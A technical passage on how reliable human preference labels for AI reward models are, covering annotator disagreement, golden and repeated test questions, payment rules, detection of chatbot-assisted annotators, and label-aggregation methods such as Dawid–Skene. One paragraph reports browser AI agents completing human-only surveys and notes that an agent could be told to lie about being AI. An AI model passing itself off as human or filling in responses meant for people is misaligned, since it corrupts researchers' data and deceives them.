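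The measurements mostly fit this account. Slight preferences were less repeatable than preferences in general in the three-day retest. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, pairs of annotators agreed on 56–69% of items about contested topics and on more than 90% of items about clear-cut ones. The exception is Jha's analysis of MultiPref, in which the crowd and expert majorities differed about as often when the two language models were far apart in quality (51.4%) as when they were close (48.1%). This is a weak test because the gap that matters is between the two responses, and a good model can write a poor answer.

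### Missing knowledge, inattention and shortcuts

Errors on close pairs go in both directions and tend to cancel, but annotators who lack relevant knowledge often err in the same direction. In the study of empathy, crowd annotators consistently gave higher ratings than experts. The researchers suggest that people without training in theories of empathic communication judged the intention they perceived, not what the response expressed. If so, hiring more of them would only give a more precise estimate of the inflated rating. The same applies to the dead links that Bai and colleagues' annotators did not open. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, raises the problem of missing knowledge in mathematics and programming, where a human annotator may be unable to solve the task.

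Inattention is simpler to model. If an annotator clicks at random on a fraction c of comparisons and is right with probability p on the rest, her overall accuracy is (1 − c)p + c/2. Someone who is normally right 90% of the time but clicks at random on 15% of comparisons is right 84% of the time overall. The frequency of inattention is hard to estimate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements, or 16%, but that total includes incomplete response pairs and other abnormal behaviour as well as failed attention checks.

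Annotators may also rely on features they can see at a glance, such as length, headings and lists. These shortcuts can raise both consistency and agreement, so detecting them requires comparing the labels with trusted answers. According to earlier work that Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite, preference labels often favour longer responses. MultiPref also contains 1.78 labels favouring the second response for every label favouring the first. This could be because annotators habitually chose one side of the screen, or because better responses tended to appear second.

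Annotators sometimes choose the longer response without using length as a shortcut. Joy made no mistake in the passport example, but her label is identical to that of someone who took length as a sign of quality and read no further.

### When annotators have reasons to disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to find out why annotators disagree by reading the responses they disagreed about. They called a pair of responses diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref 39% of pairs are diverging, and in HelpSteer2 24% are. The researchers developed a list of ten reasons for disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. A pair can have several reasons, so the percentages for the reasons add up to more than 100.

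| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
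| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database software) is ambiguous. One response was written as a server introducing itself and describing its virtues. The other displayed a command prompt, ready for input. Both readings are sensible, so an annotator who rejects either response hasn't made a mistake.

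Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual taste rather than error. They estimate that factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreements. Reward models trained on the same labels still favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

The conclusion is stronger than the method allows. The taxonomy has no category for careless or random answers, so the researchers could not have counted any. The errors in the last row of the table are the language model's, which some annotators missed or considered unimportant. The researchers also inferred the reasons for disagreement from the texts, but two responses may differ visibly in length while the annotators split because the choice was close. When three of the researchers classified 50 new pairs from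 each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, higher than the annotators' but well short of full agreement. The study does establish that most disputed pairs contain something reasonable people could disagree about, which is evidence against treating all disagreement as error.

Some of this disagreement disappears when annotators get clearer instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images and text, used three expert annotators per example. With improved instructions, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%, and unanimous agreement on whether a single response was correct rose from 61% to 75%.

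### When there may be no settled preference

People asked for a preference will usually give one, even if they had none before. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same can happen with labels for AI systems. Their evidence comes from two datasets of scores rather than comparisons. In PRISM, people scored chat responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

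Annotators for preference datasets rarely rate the same thing twice, so the researchers searched automatically for prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted a difference of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. By this measure, 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these one prompt was more harmful than the other, so some difference in score was correct. For the other three pairs, which had equivalent content, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to the same request worded differently.

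In PRISM, the median annotator was inconsistent in 56% of their cases, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that the problem is not confined to a few bad annotators. But only 20% of all cases were inconsistent, so the more inconsistent half of the annotators can have supplied at most about a third of the cases. Many of those individual rates probably rest on very few ratings.

The clearest examples are 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same prompt and response very different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, where the content offers no real basis for a preference. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and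 54, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of the remaining five, four looked like misunderstandings of the task and one like a genuine but unsettled view. The researchers chose all 44 because they were inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to labels in general.

These inconsistencies do not average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

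The new verdicts are not necessarily better, because removing any large group of annotators would flip some close votes. The rating scale may also create part of the pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

In the same study, demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent people were. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by recruiting a particular type of person, and has to look at how people answer. Inattention does not seem to be the whole explanation, since people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent.

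It is unclear how far this applies to preference labels, because comparisons tend to be more consistent than scores. The rates in PRISM and PluriHarms may therefore overstate the problem. The three-day retest did use comparisons, and its 68% is still low, but only ten people took part. Consistency checks also can't detect a consistent misreading, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" passes every check, even if the developer meant "comforting".

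### Expert annotators

For some tasks, hiring experts mostly confirms the crowd's labels. In the hate-speech study, an independent expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers, and agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual crowd annotators more (mean kappa 0.65) than those annotators agreed with each other (0.47). This is what one would expect if the crowd applied the same standard as the expert, but less precisely.

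Mental health is a harder case. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists first practised together for 90 minutes and used the same detailed rubric, with eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales, while 0.40 is a common minimum for acceptable reliability.

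The psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries, meaning how clearly a response explained the limits of what an AI system can offer. Alpha was −0.203, so they disagreed more than chance would predict. One of them gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that they disagreed because they applied different standards. The stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

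Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement is a matter of principle, and that an average of the ratings represents nobody's clinical judgement. The interviews support this conclusion on boundaries. The reliability figures somewhat exaggerate the general problem, because when a rater gives nearly everything the same score, there is little variation to agree about. Kappa was zero in *PairPref* for the same reason. The typical deviation was a modest 0.60 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Raters disagreed slightly more about responses that might reinforce hallucinations than about those concerning suicide, although the researchers report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm.

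Comparisons would remove disagreement caused by differences in strictness, but not disagreement caused by different priorities. One of the three looked first for anything that could hurt the user, while another gave most weight to empathy and practical next steps, because a cold response might lead someone to close the chat and not try again. These two could well disagree every time they compared a cautious but impersonal reply with a warmer, slightly riskier one.

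Experts also disagree on less sensitive subjects. MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chat models, includes judgements by its creators and by experts they recruited. Jha compared the two groups on 246 items where each was unanimous, and the groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of them. That is almost the same as the 9.2% disagreement between crowd annotators and experts in MultiPref.

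## Screening, checking and paying annotators

Developers can try to keep out annotators who don't read the options by testing applicants, hiding checks among the ordinary comparisons, recording how long each answer takes and paying a bonus for careful work. No test can select annotators who will always agree, because even experts who read carefully choose opposite winners on some comparisons.

### Qualification tests

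Suppose a developer gives applicants ten two-way questions with known answers and accepts anyone who gets at least eight right. Someone who clicks at random passes 5.5% of the time, because 56 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers have at least eight right. An annotator who is right 80% of the time gets eight, nine or ten right with probability 0.302 + 0.268 + 0.107 = 0.68, so she fails 32% of the time.

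| Pass mark | Random clicker passes | Annotator with 80% accuracy fails | Annotator with 95% accuracy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 17.2% | 12.1% | 0.1% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 32.2% | 1.2% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 62.4% | 8.6% |
| 14 of 20 | 5.8% | 8.7% | Under 0.1% |

If 200 of 1,000 applicants click at random and the rest are right 80% of the time, a test that requires at least eight correct answers out of ten admits about 11 random clickers and 542 competent applicants. Random clickers make up 2% of those admitted, but more than half of those rejected (258 of 447) are competent.

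The developer can reduce this waste by asking more questions or easier ones. An annotator who picks the better of two similar responses 80% of the time may get 95% right when the difference is obvious, while someone clicking at random does no better on easier questions. Annotators who pass even a good test may become careless after several hundred comparisons, so developers also need checks during the work.

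### The careful-or-random model

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe an annotator with two modes. On each comparison she answers with care with probability η, and otherwise she picks at random. If a share p of careful people would choose A, then

P(she chooses A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

The formula has the same form as the one for inattentive clicking, but p is now a share of opinion rather than the chance of being right. The model therefore doesn't require every comparison to have a correct answer.

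The developer can't observe η and has to estimate it from the labels. Comparisons on which careful people largely agree are much more useful for this than comparisons that divide them. If 98% of careful people prefer A, an annotator who is always careful chooses A 98% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of comparisons does so 88% of the time. If only 60% of careful people prefer A, the two figures are 60% and 58%. At an even split, both annotators choose A half the time, so the comparison can't be used to tell them apart.

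The model assumes that an annotator is equally likely to be careful on every comparison, which is doubtful if some responses are long and tedious. In another version of the model in the same paper, carelessness shrinks every reward gap, much as the continuous reliability parameters in reward learning do.

### What makes a good test question

Test questions with known answers, hidden among ordinary comparisons, are often called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two requirements for them from their model. Nearly all careful annotators should give the same answer, and the question should look like the others, so that annotators aren't careful only on the test questions. One dataset has a comparison that would make a bad golden question, because both responses give a long, sensible history of the bed and a careful annotator could pick either.

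It is easy to write a bad test question. In the passport example, a developer who knows that response A contains a dead link might use the original pair as a test, with B as the right answer. Ines, Marek and Joy would all fail, even though Marek had checked the link and Joy likes thorough answers. A better test would show two copies of response A that differ only in whether the link works. Marek would pass that test, but Ines would fail it.

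Liu, Cai and colleagues find test questions in bulk by taking the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts then check them. On most of six preference datasets, one of which was labelled by GPT-4, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons with the highest confidence. The expert check matters because a reward model can be confidently wrong, for instance about dead links.

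They tried the method on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer response in nine pairs of responses to risky requests. Two of the nine pairs were test questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the test questions were ordinary-looking pairs chosen with a reward model. The other 45 saw the same two pairs, but with a sentence in the prompt telling them which response to select.

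| Test questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Annotators who passed either kind of test also did better on the other questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking questions distinguish annotators better, because the gap between those who passed and those who failed is 11 points instead of 7. The experiment is too small to establish this. With 45 people per version and seven scored pairs each, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of at least five points, however many people failed. One question in the instructed version was also flawed, because the added sentence told annotators to select a response about humiliating a former partner online, although their task was to choose the safer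 response.

The annotators who failed the test were still right on more than 80% of the other pairs. If careful answers to these pairs are always right, these annotators answered about 62% of the pairs carefully, so discarding all their labels would lose a lot of good work. Someone clicking at random had a one-in-four chance of passing, because there were only two test questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of test questions, or up to a hundred, partly because annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

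### Expert checks and repeated questions

Instead of preparing questions in advance, a developer can have an expert relabel some of an annotator's comparisons. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use the careful-or-random model to work out how many this takes. If the annotator chooses A with probability p when she is careful, and the expert chooses A with probability q, then

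P(they agree) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

If a careful annotator and an expert each independently have a 95% chance of picking the better response in a clear comparison, they agree 90.5% of the time. An annotator who clicks at random agrees with the expert 50% of the time. In a close comparison, where the careful annotator and the expert each have only a 60% chance of picking the better response, their agreement falls to 52%, while the random clicker's stays at 50%. An expert who rechecks close comparisons therefore learns almost nothing about whether the annotator was careful.

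Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how close the comparisons are in four datasets. In three of them, even the best possible test would need roughly 100 to 500 rechecked labels to identify, with reasonable confidence, annotators who are not fully careful. In the fourth, where most preferences are clear, it would need far fewer. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check could take hundreds of expert labels per person, so many that the developer might as well hire the experts to do the annotation.

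Their alternative is to show an annotator some comparisons twice. A random clicker repeats her answer half the time. A careful annotator usually repeats hers, but the model lets her second answer be a fresh guess with probability δ:

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.1, a fully careful annotator gives the same answer 95% of the time when a question is repeated, and one who is careful on 80% of comparisons gives the same answer 86% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that, over a wide range of conditions, repeating questions identifies careless annotators with fewer checks than comparing their answers with expert labels. The advantage was clearest where the comparisons were close. Each repeat requires an extra label but no expert.

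That advantage depends on δ being small and unrelated to how close the comparison is, and the available evidence gives little support for this. The 68% repeat rate in the three-day retest implies that η(1 − δ) was about 0.36. The participants may have been careful about a third of the time and perfectly consistent when careful, or always careful but often unsure. Repeated questions can't distinguish these explanations, so it is safer to repeat comparisons that are fairly clear.

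Repeats should also reverse the order of the two options. Someone who always clicks the left side will then contradict herself every time.

### Bonuses and time limits

Checks affect annotators' behaviour only if the results have consequences for them. Both papers model the developer and the annotator as players in a game. The developer announces a payment rule, and the annotator decides how careful to be by weighing the expected pay against the effort. The developer sees only the check results, and wants the annotator to be as careful as it would require if it could observe care directly.

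A simple rule is to pay a fixed bonus to anyone who passes a set share of the checks. If there are many checks, an annotator who works well above the pass mark is almost certain of the bonus, so she can relax until she is only slightly above it. More checks therefore measure her work more precisely but also let her aim closer to the mark. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that with this bonus, the developer's loss compared with perfect observation shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. The loss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, if pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss by about 56% under the fixed bonus and 75% under proportional pay.

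These rates describe what happens as n grows, so they don't show which rule is cheaper at 20 checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues also point out that a fixed bonus lets the developer use the pass mark to hold annotators to a definite standard. There is little evidence from real annotators for either result. Everyone in the Prolific experiment was offered the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anybody more careful. A bonus also rewards whatever the check measures. If the check relies on repeated questions, annotators can do well by consistently applying a simple rule such as "choose the longer one".

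Minimum time limits catch people who answer faster than anyone could read. The limit has to fit the task, since a few seconds may be enough to compare two game clips but not two research reports. An annotator can get around it by waiting before she clicks. Time limits also do little to catch annotators who get their answers from a chatbot. In a survey reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), suspected chatbot users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to expect chatbot users to be unusually fast.

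### Annotators who use language models

Concern about crowd workers using language models to do their tasks began in the first year that chatbots were widely available. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarization task. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a summer 2024 study in which about a third of Prolific respondents reported using one for open-ended survey questions.

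Xu and Malkin collected more recent data in July and August 2025, from 250 people in the United States who answered a survey about drones and privacy. They recorded keystrokes and flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per written question, or who admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, this flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Everyone had an approval rating above 98% on their platform, so screening by rating did not keep these people out. The figures are only estimates of AI use, because nobody knows which answers a model wrote. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

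Ordinary checks gave mixed results:

- Of the suspected users, 67% passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots answer this question correctly, so the suspects may have used a chatbot for the written questions and clicked carelessly through the rest.
- All the Prolific participants denied using AI, while 39% of those on Mechanical Turk admitted it.
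- Asking people not to use AI lowered the number of suspects on Prolific from four in 50 to none, a difference that could easily be chance.
- Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were then irrelevant or as short as "yes".

In February 2026 Xu and Malkin also tested browser agents, which are AI systems that can fill in web forms. Google's Gemini agent refused every time. Anthropic's Claude agent completed many surveys but refused all 30 that asked participants not to use AI, while Perplexity's agent completed seven of those 30. Agents that finished a survey nearly always reported that they were AI, so it is worth asking respondents directly whether they are AI, though a user could instruct an agent to lie.

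Preference labelling is harder to monitor than a survey because an annotator can copy two responses into a chatbot, ask which is better and click on the answer without pasting anything back. Test questions and repeated questions may not catch this, because a good model will get clear comparisons right and often give the same answer again. Developers can partly address the problem by occasionally asking for a short written reason, which gives them some text to examine.

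Requesters can also look for copied answers in the labels themselves, but checking how often annotators agree with one another can backfire. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4's labels on a preference dataset were more strongly related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other, so annotators who copied GPT-4 would have scored well on an agreement check.

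This method tests whether an annotator contributes anything that a language model does not. The developer has the model label the comparisons, then separates those where it chose A from those where it chose B. Within each group, an annotator's score is how often she agrees with a colleague on the same comparison, minus how often her answers match the colleague's answers to different comparisons. Suppose that people choose A on 80% of the comparisons where the model chose A. An annotator who copies the model always answers A in this group, so she agrees with the colleague 80% of the time in both cases and scores zero. An annotator who clicks at random also scores about zero. A careful annotator might agree with the colleague 90% of the time on the same comparison but only 68% on different ones, because both of them notice when the model is wrong, and she would score 0.22.

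Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref by replacing some of the real annotators with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, clicked at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured how often a real annotator scored higher than a cheat. The method averaged 85%, compared with 65–70% for four others, including Dawid and Skene's. In the worst tenth of trials, the other methods fell to 45% or below, so they tended to rank cheats above real annotators.

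This result is promising, but it depends on favourable conditions. The developer's labels and the cheats' labels came from the same model, and the method works less well when they come from different models. The simulated cheats also followed simple strategies. An annotator who reads the responses and combines her own view with the chatbot's would be much harder to detect. Some of the real annotators scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they were also cheating or had difficult comparisons.

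### Labels from ordinary users

Chatbots sometimes show a user two responses and ask which is better. The user has no duty to answer carefully, and the developer can't insert test questions or repeats because the user writes the prompts. *Users as Annotators* therefore has two different models write the responses. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often, while inattentive users should choose each model's about equally often.

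The paper uses the careful-or-random model again. If fully attentive users prefer the stronger model 74% of the time, a user who is attentive on 98% of comparisons should choose it about 37 times in 50, and one who is attentive on 20% about 27 times. EM estimates how attentiveness varies across users and how attentive each user probably is, given her choices. The 74% has to come from another source, because someone who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive when the true rate is 60%, or attentive a fifth of the time when it is 100%. The developer can estimate the true rate by having experts label a few tens of comparisons.

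The paper tests the idea on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. A reward model supplied the attentive answers. The researchers removed the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained a language model on the remaining labels with DPO. In four settings, its win rate against the original model was one to six percentage points higher than after training on all the labels. When the same model wrote both responses, filtering made no difference (59% either way), although removing users by their true attentiveness raised the win rate to 67%. Filtering also leaves less data for training. The best cut-off removed few users when most were attentive and more when many were casual.

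Real users may be harder to classify, because the main version of the method assumes that attentive users all prefer the stronger model equally often. Someone who asks only simple questions that both models answer well will split her choices evenly, however carefully she reads. Someone who likes short answers may prefer the weaker model, and her taste will make her look inattentive.

### Careless answers and minority views

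The main objection to screening is that most checks treat disagreement as a sign of carelessness, so they can remove sincere minorities together with random clickers. Suppose that, on some kind of comparison, an annotator's careful answer is A 20% of the time and the expert's is A 90% of the time. By the formula for expert checks, they agree on 26% of these comparisons when she is careful and on 50% when she clicks at random, so her agreement with the expert falls as she works more carefully.

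Liu, Wang and colleagues accept that an unusual label is not necessarily a mistake, so they suggest repeating questions to compare each annotator only with herself. This protects people with firm minority views, but not people who are torn. Consistency can also be related to opinion, as it was in the PluriHarms data, where removing inconsistent annotators flipped some verdicts on harm.

Another option is to test annotators only on things that don't depend on taste, such as whether they noticed a dead link or a wrong date. Such questions are fairer to people with minority preferences, but an annotator can pass them and still be careless about tone or usefulness. Choosing questions by a reward model's confidence is riskier, because high confidence may reflect only that most people prefer one response.

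Before discarding labels, developers can also check how often the rejected annotators agree with one another on the same comparisons. Random clickers agree only as often as chance predicts, so higher agreement means that something else connects these annotators. They may share a habit or use the same chatbot, but they may also be applying a criterion of their own, which a developer could model separately instead of deleting their labels.

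## Combining several labels for the same comparison

Annotators who pass every check still make mistakes, though often on different comparisons. If several people label the same comparison, a developer can combine their answers, most simply by majority vote. When annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, one label is right in 70% of cases, the majority of three in 78.4% and the majority of five in 83.7%. (The figure for three adds the chance that all are right, 0.7³ = 0.343, to the chance that exactly two are, 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441.)

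A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight, so it can be less accurate than the best annotator alone. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. Their majority vote is right 79.2% of the time. The two weaker annotators overrule the best one on 18% of comparisons, and they are wrong in four out of five of those cases.

### Weighting the votes

The developer can repair this if she knows how accurate each annotator is. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone answers. An annotator with accuracy p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to choose A if A is better as she is if B is better. If annotators err independently, the ratios multiply:

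P(A better) / P(B better) = (product of p/(1 − p) over votes for A) × (product of (1 − p)/p over votes for B)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Each annotator then adds log(p/(1 − p)), her log-odds weight, to the side she chose, and the side with the larger total is more likely to be right.

An accuracy of 90% gives a weight of 2.20, and an accuracy of 60% gives 0.41. The two weaker annotators have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can no longer overrule the best one, and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. Overruling her would take six annotators with 60% accuracy. If the two weaker annotators were right 80% of the time, their combined weight of 2.77 would be enough to overrule her, and the vote would be right 92.8% of the time, more often than any single annotator. An annotator who clicks at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative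 weight, so her vote for A counts as evidence for B.

The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. If three annotators copy their answers from one chatbot that is right 70% of the time, their three labels contain no more information than one. But the formula gives a 93% chance that their unanimous answer is right.

Partly shared mistakes are probably more common. Suppose 20% of comparisons contain a trap, such as a dead link in the more attractive response. Each annotator is right on 10% of these comparisons and 85% of the others, or 70% overall. The majority of five annotators is then right on 78.0% of comparisons instead of 83.7%, and adding more annotators cannot raise this above 80%.

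The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes one remedy, which is to find groups of annotators whose answers are unusually similar, combine each group's answers into one, and then combine the results across groups. In a test with 80 simulated annotators, this worked better than ignoring the groups. It helps when some annotators copy each other, but not when all of them are misled in the same way.

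### The Dawid–Skene model

Developers rarely know their annotators' accuracies, but they can estimate them with Dawid and Skene's method. It describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table whose entry C(t, k) is the probability that she answers k when the correct answer is t. When the possible answers are A, B and tie, the table can represent someone who presses "tie" to avoid a decision, which a single accuracy figure cannot.

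EM usually starts from the majority verdicts. In the expectation step, it computes the probability q(t) of each possible correct answer to a comparison:

q(t) is proportional to d(t) × (product of C(t, k) over the annotators who labelled it, where k is each one's answer)

Here d(t) is the share of all comparisons whose correct answer is t. In the maximization step, EM re-estimates each annotator's table by counting her answers, with each comparison weighted by these probabilities:

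C(t, k) = (sum of q(t) over comparisons that she answered k) / (sum of q(t) over all comparisons that she labelled)

The new d(t) is the average of q(t), and the two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

Suppose A is better in 40% of comparisons, B is better in 40%, and the options are equal in 20%. Ines answers A and Marek answers "tie". Ines answers A 70% of the time when A is better, 30% when the options are equal and 10% when B is better. Marek avoids decisions, so he answers "tie" 80% of the time when the options are equal but also 50% of the time when they are not. Multiplying the share of each case by the probabilities of the two answers gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.140 for A, 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.048 for a tie and 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.020 for B. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 67%, 23% and 10%. In the next maximization step, Marek's answer counts as 0.67 of a case in which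 he answered "tie" although A was better.

The method needs overlapping labels from at least three people, because the agreement rate between two people doesn't determine how accurate each of them is. If two annotators agree on 68% of comparisons, both could be right 80% of the time, or one could be right 95% of the time and the other 70%. The method also needs most annotators to be better than chance, because a crowd that is usually wrong produces the same pattern of agreement as one that is usually right.

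The model assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same on every comparison, which is a weakness for preference labels. Errors tend to concentrate on close pairs, where all annotators are more likely to be wrong at once. Some later models also estimate how difficult each comparison is, but this means estimating more quantities from the same labels. The model also assumes that each comparison has one correct answer, so an annotator who judges by a criterion that most others don't use looks unreliable.

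### The spectral meta-learner

A faster method reads the accuracies directly from how often annotators agree. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*. They code a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and show that if errors are independent, the covariance between the votes of annotators i and j is

(2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)(1 − b²)

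where a is an annotator's balanced accuracy (the average of her accuracy when A is better and when B is better), and b is the difference between the shares of comparisons that A and B should win. If the designers shuffle the order of the options, b is close to zero.

For the annotators with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the values of 2a − 1 are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The covariance between the best annotator and either of the others is 0.16, and between the other two it is 0.04. A developer can recover the best annotator's value from these covariances alone, because 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which is 0.8 squared.

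With more annotators, the spectral meta-learner computes one number per person so that the pairwise products of these numbers best reproduce the whole table of covariances. The numbers form the table's leading eigenvector, and the method uses them as voting weights. They approximate the log-odds weights well for accuracies near 50% but are too small for very good annotators. In the example, the best annotator's weight is four times that of each weaker annotator, when it should be 5.4 times. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do less well when one annotator is far better than the rest.

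Estimating the covariances accurately also requires many shared comparisons. With 100 comparisons, each estimate has an error of about 0.1, more than twice the covariance of 0.04 between the two weaker annotators. In a simulation with 100 voters and 600 items, the most accurate voter got the largest weight in at least 80% of runs.

Parisi and colleagues also studied what they call a cartel, a group that votes for a target of its own. The spectral meta-learner ignores a small cartel whose target is unrelated to the truth, whereas a majority vote does not. But their theorem implies that whether a cartel is small enough to ignore depends on how closely its members agree as well as on their number. Suppose eleven annotators are right 70% of the time, and four always choose the longer response, in a dataset where length has nothing to do with quality. The sum of (2a − 1)², where a is each annotator's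 accuracy, is 11 × 0.16 = 1.76 for the eleven. It is 4 for the four, if their accuracy is measured against their own target. The larger sum determines the leading eigenvector, so with enough comparisons the method gives all the weight to the four and is right half the time. A simple majority would be right in about 78% of cases. A developer should therefore check what the highly weighted annotators have in common before trusting the weights.

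Ibrahim and colleagues report results for real Mechanical Turk labels on tasks with known answers. The table shows the share of combined labels that were wrong.

| Task | Items | Workers | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene with EM | Eigenvector method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% | 43.0% |
| Bird identification | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% | 27.8% |
| Textual entailment | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% | 49.1% |

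Dawid–Skene clearly improves on the vote in all three tasks. The eigenvector method, which is related to the spectral meta-learner, compares items instead of annotators and assumes that every annotator labels every item. Its failure does not directly show that the spectral meta-learner would fail, but it is a reason for caution when each person has labelled only a few items. None of these tasks involves preferences, and Dawid–Skene may help less where there is no clear correct answer.

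### Crowd-PrefRL

Chhan and colleagues applied the spectral meta-learner to reinforcement learning from preferences. In their system, Crowd-PrefRL, every crowd member labels every pair of clips, and the spectral meta-learner combines the votes into one label for the reward model. Labelling continues as the policy improves, as in the Atari experiments.

The annotators were simulated. Each followed a Bradley–Terry-like rule with randomly drawn settings for how sharply she distinguished good clips from bad ones, how much she favoured the end of a clip, and how often she pressed the wrong key (up to 20% of the time). One hundred crowds of each size (7, 11 and 15 annotators) judged clips of a simulated walking robot.

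The spectral meta-learner made fewer errors than majority vote in about 90% of crowds, mostly by 0 to 4 percentage points. Its advantage was larger when the annotators' error rates differed widely, as expected, since weighting makes no difference when all annotators are equally accurate. Crowd size had little effect. In nearly all cases, the combined labels were also more accurate than those of the crowd's best member.

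To find out whether such small gains affect a policy, Chhan and colleagues picked two crowds of 15, one in which the spectral meta-learner had an advantage of about 4 points over majority voting and one in which it had almost none. They trained policies for two simulated walking tasks and one simulated running task. With the first crowd, policies trained on the meta-learner's weighted labels earned more reward than those trained on majority labels in all three tasks, and came close to policies trained on error-free labels in the two walking tasks. With the second crowd, the differences were generally smaller.

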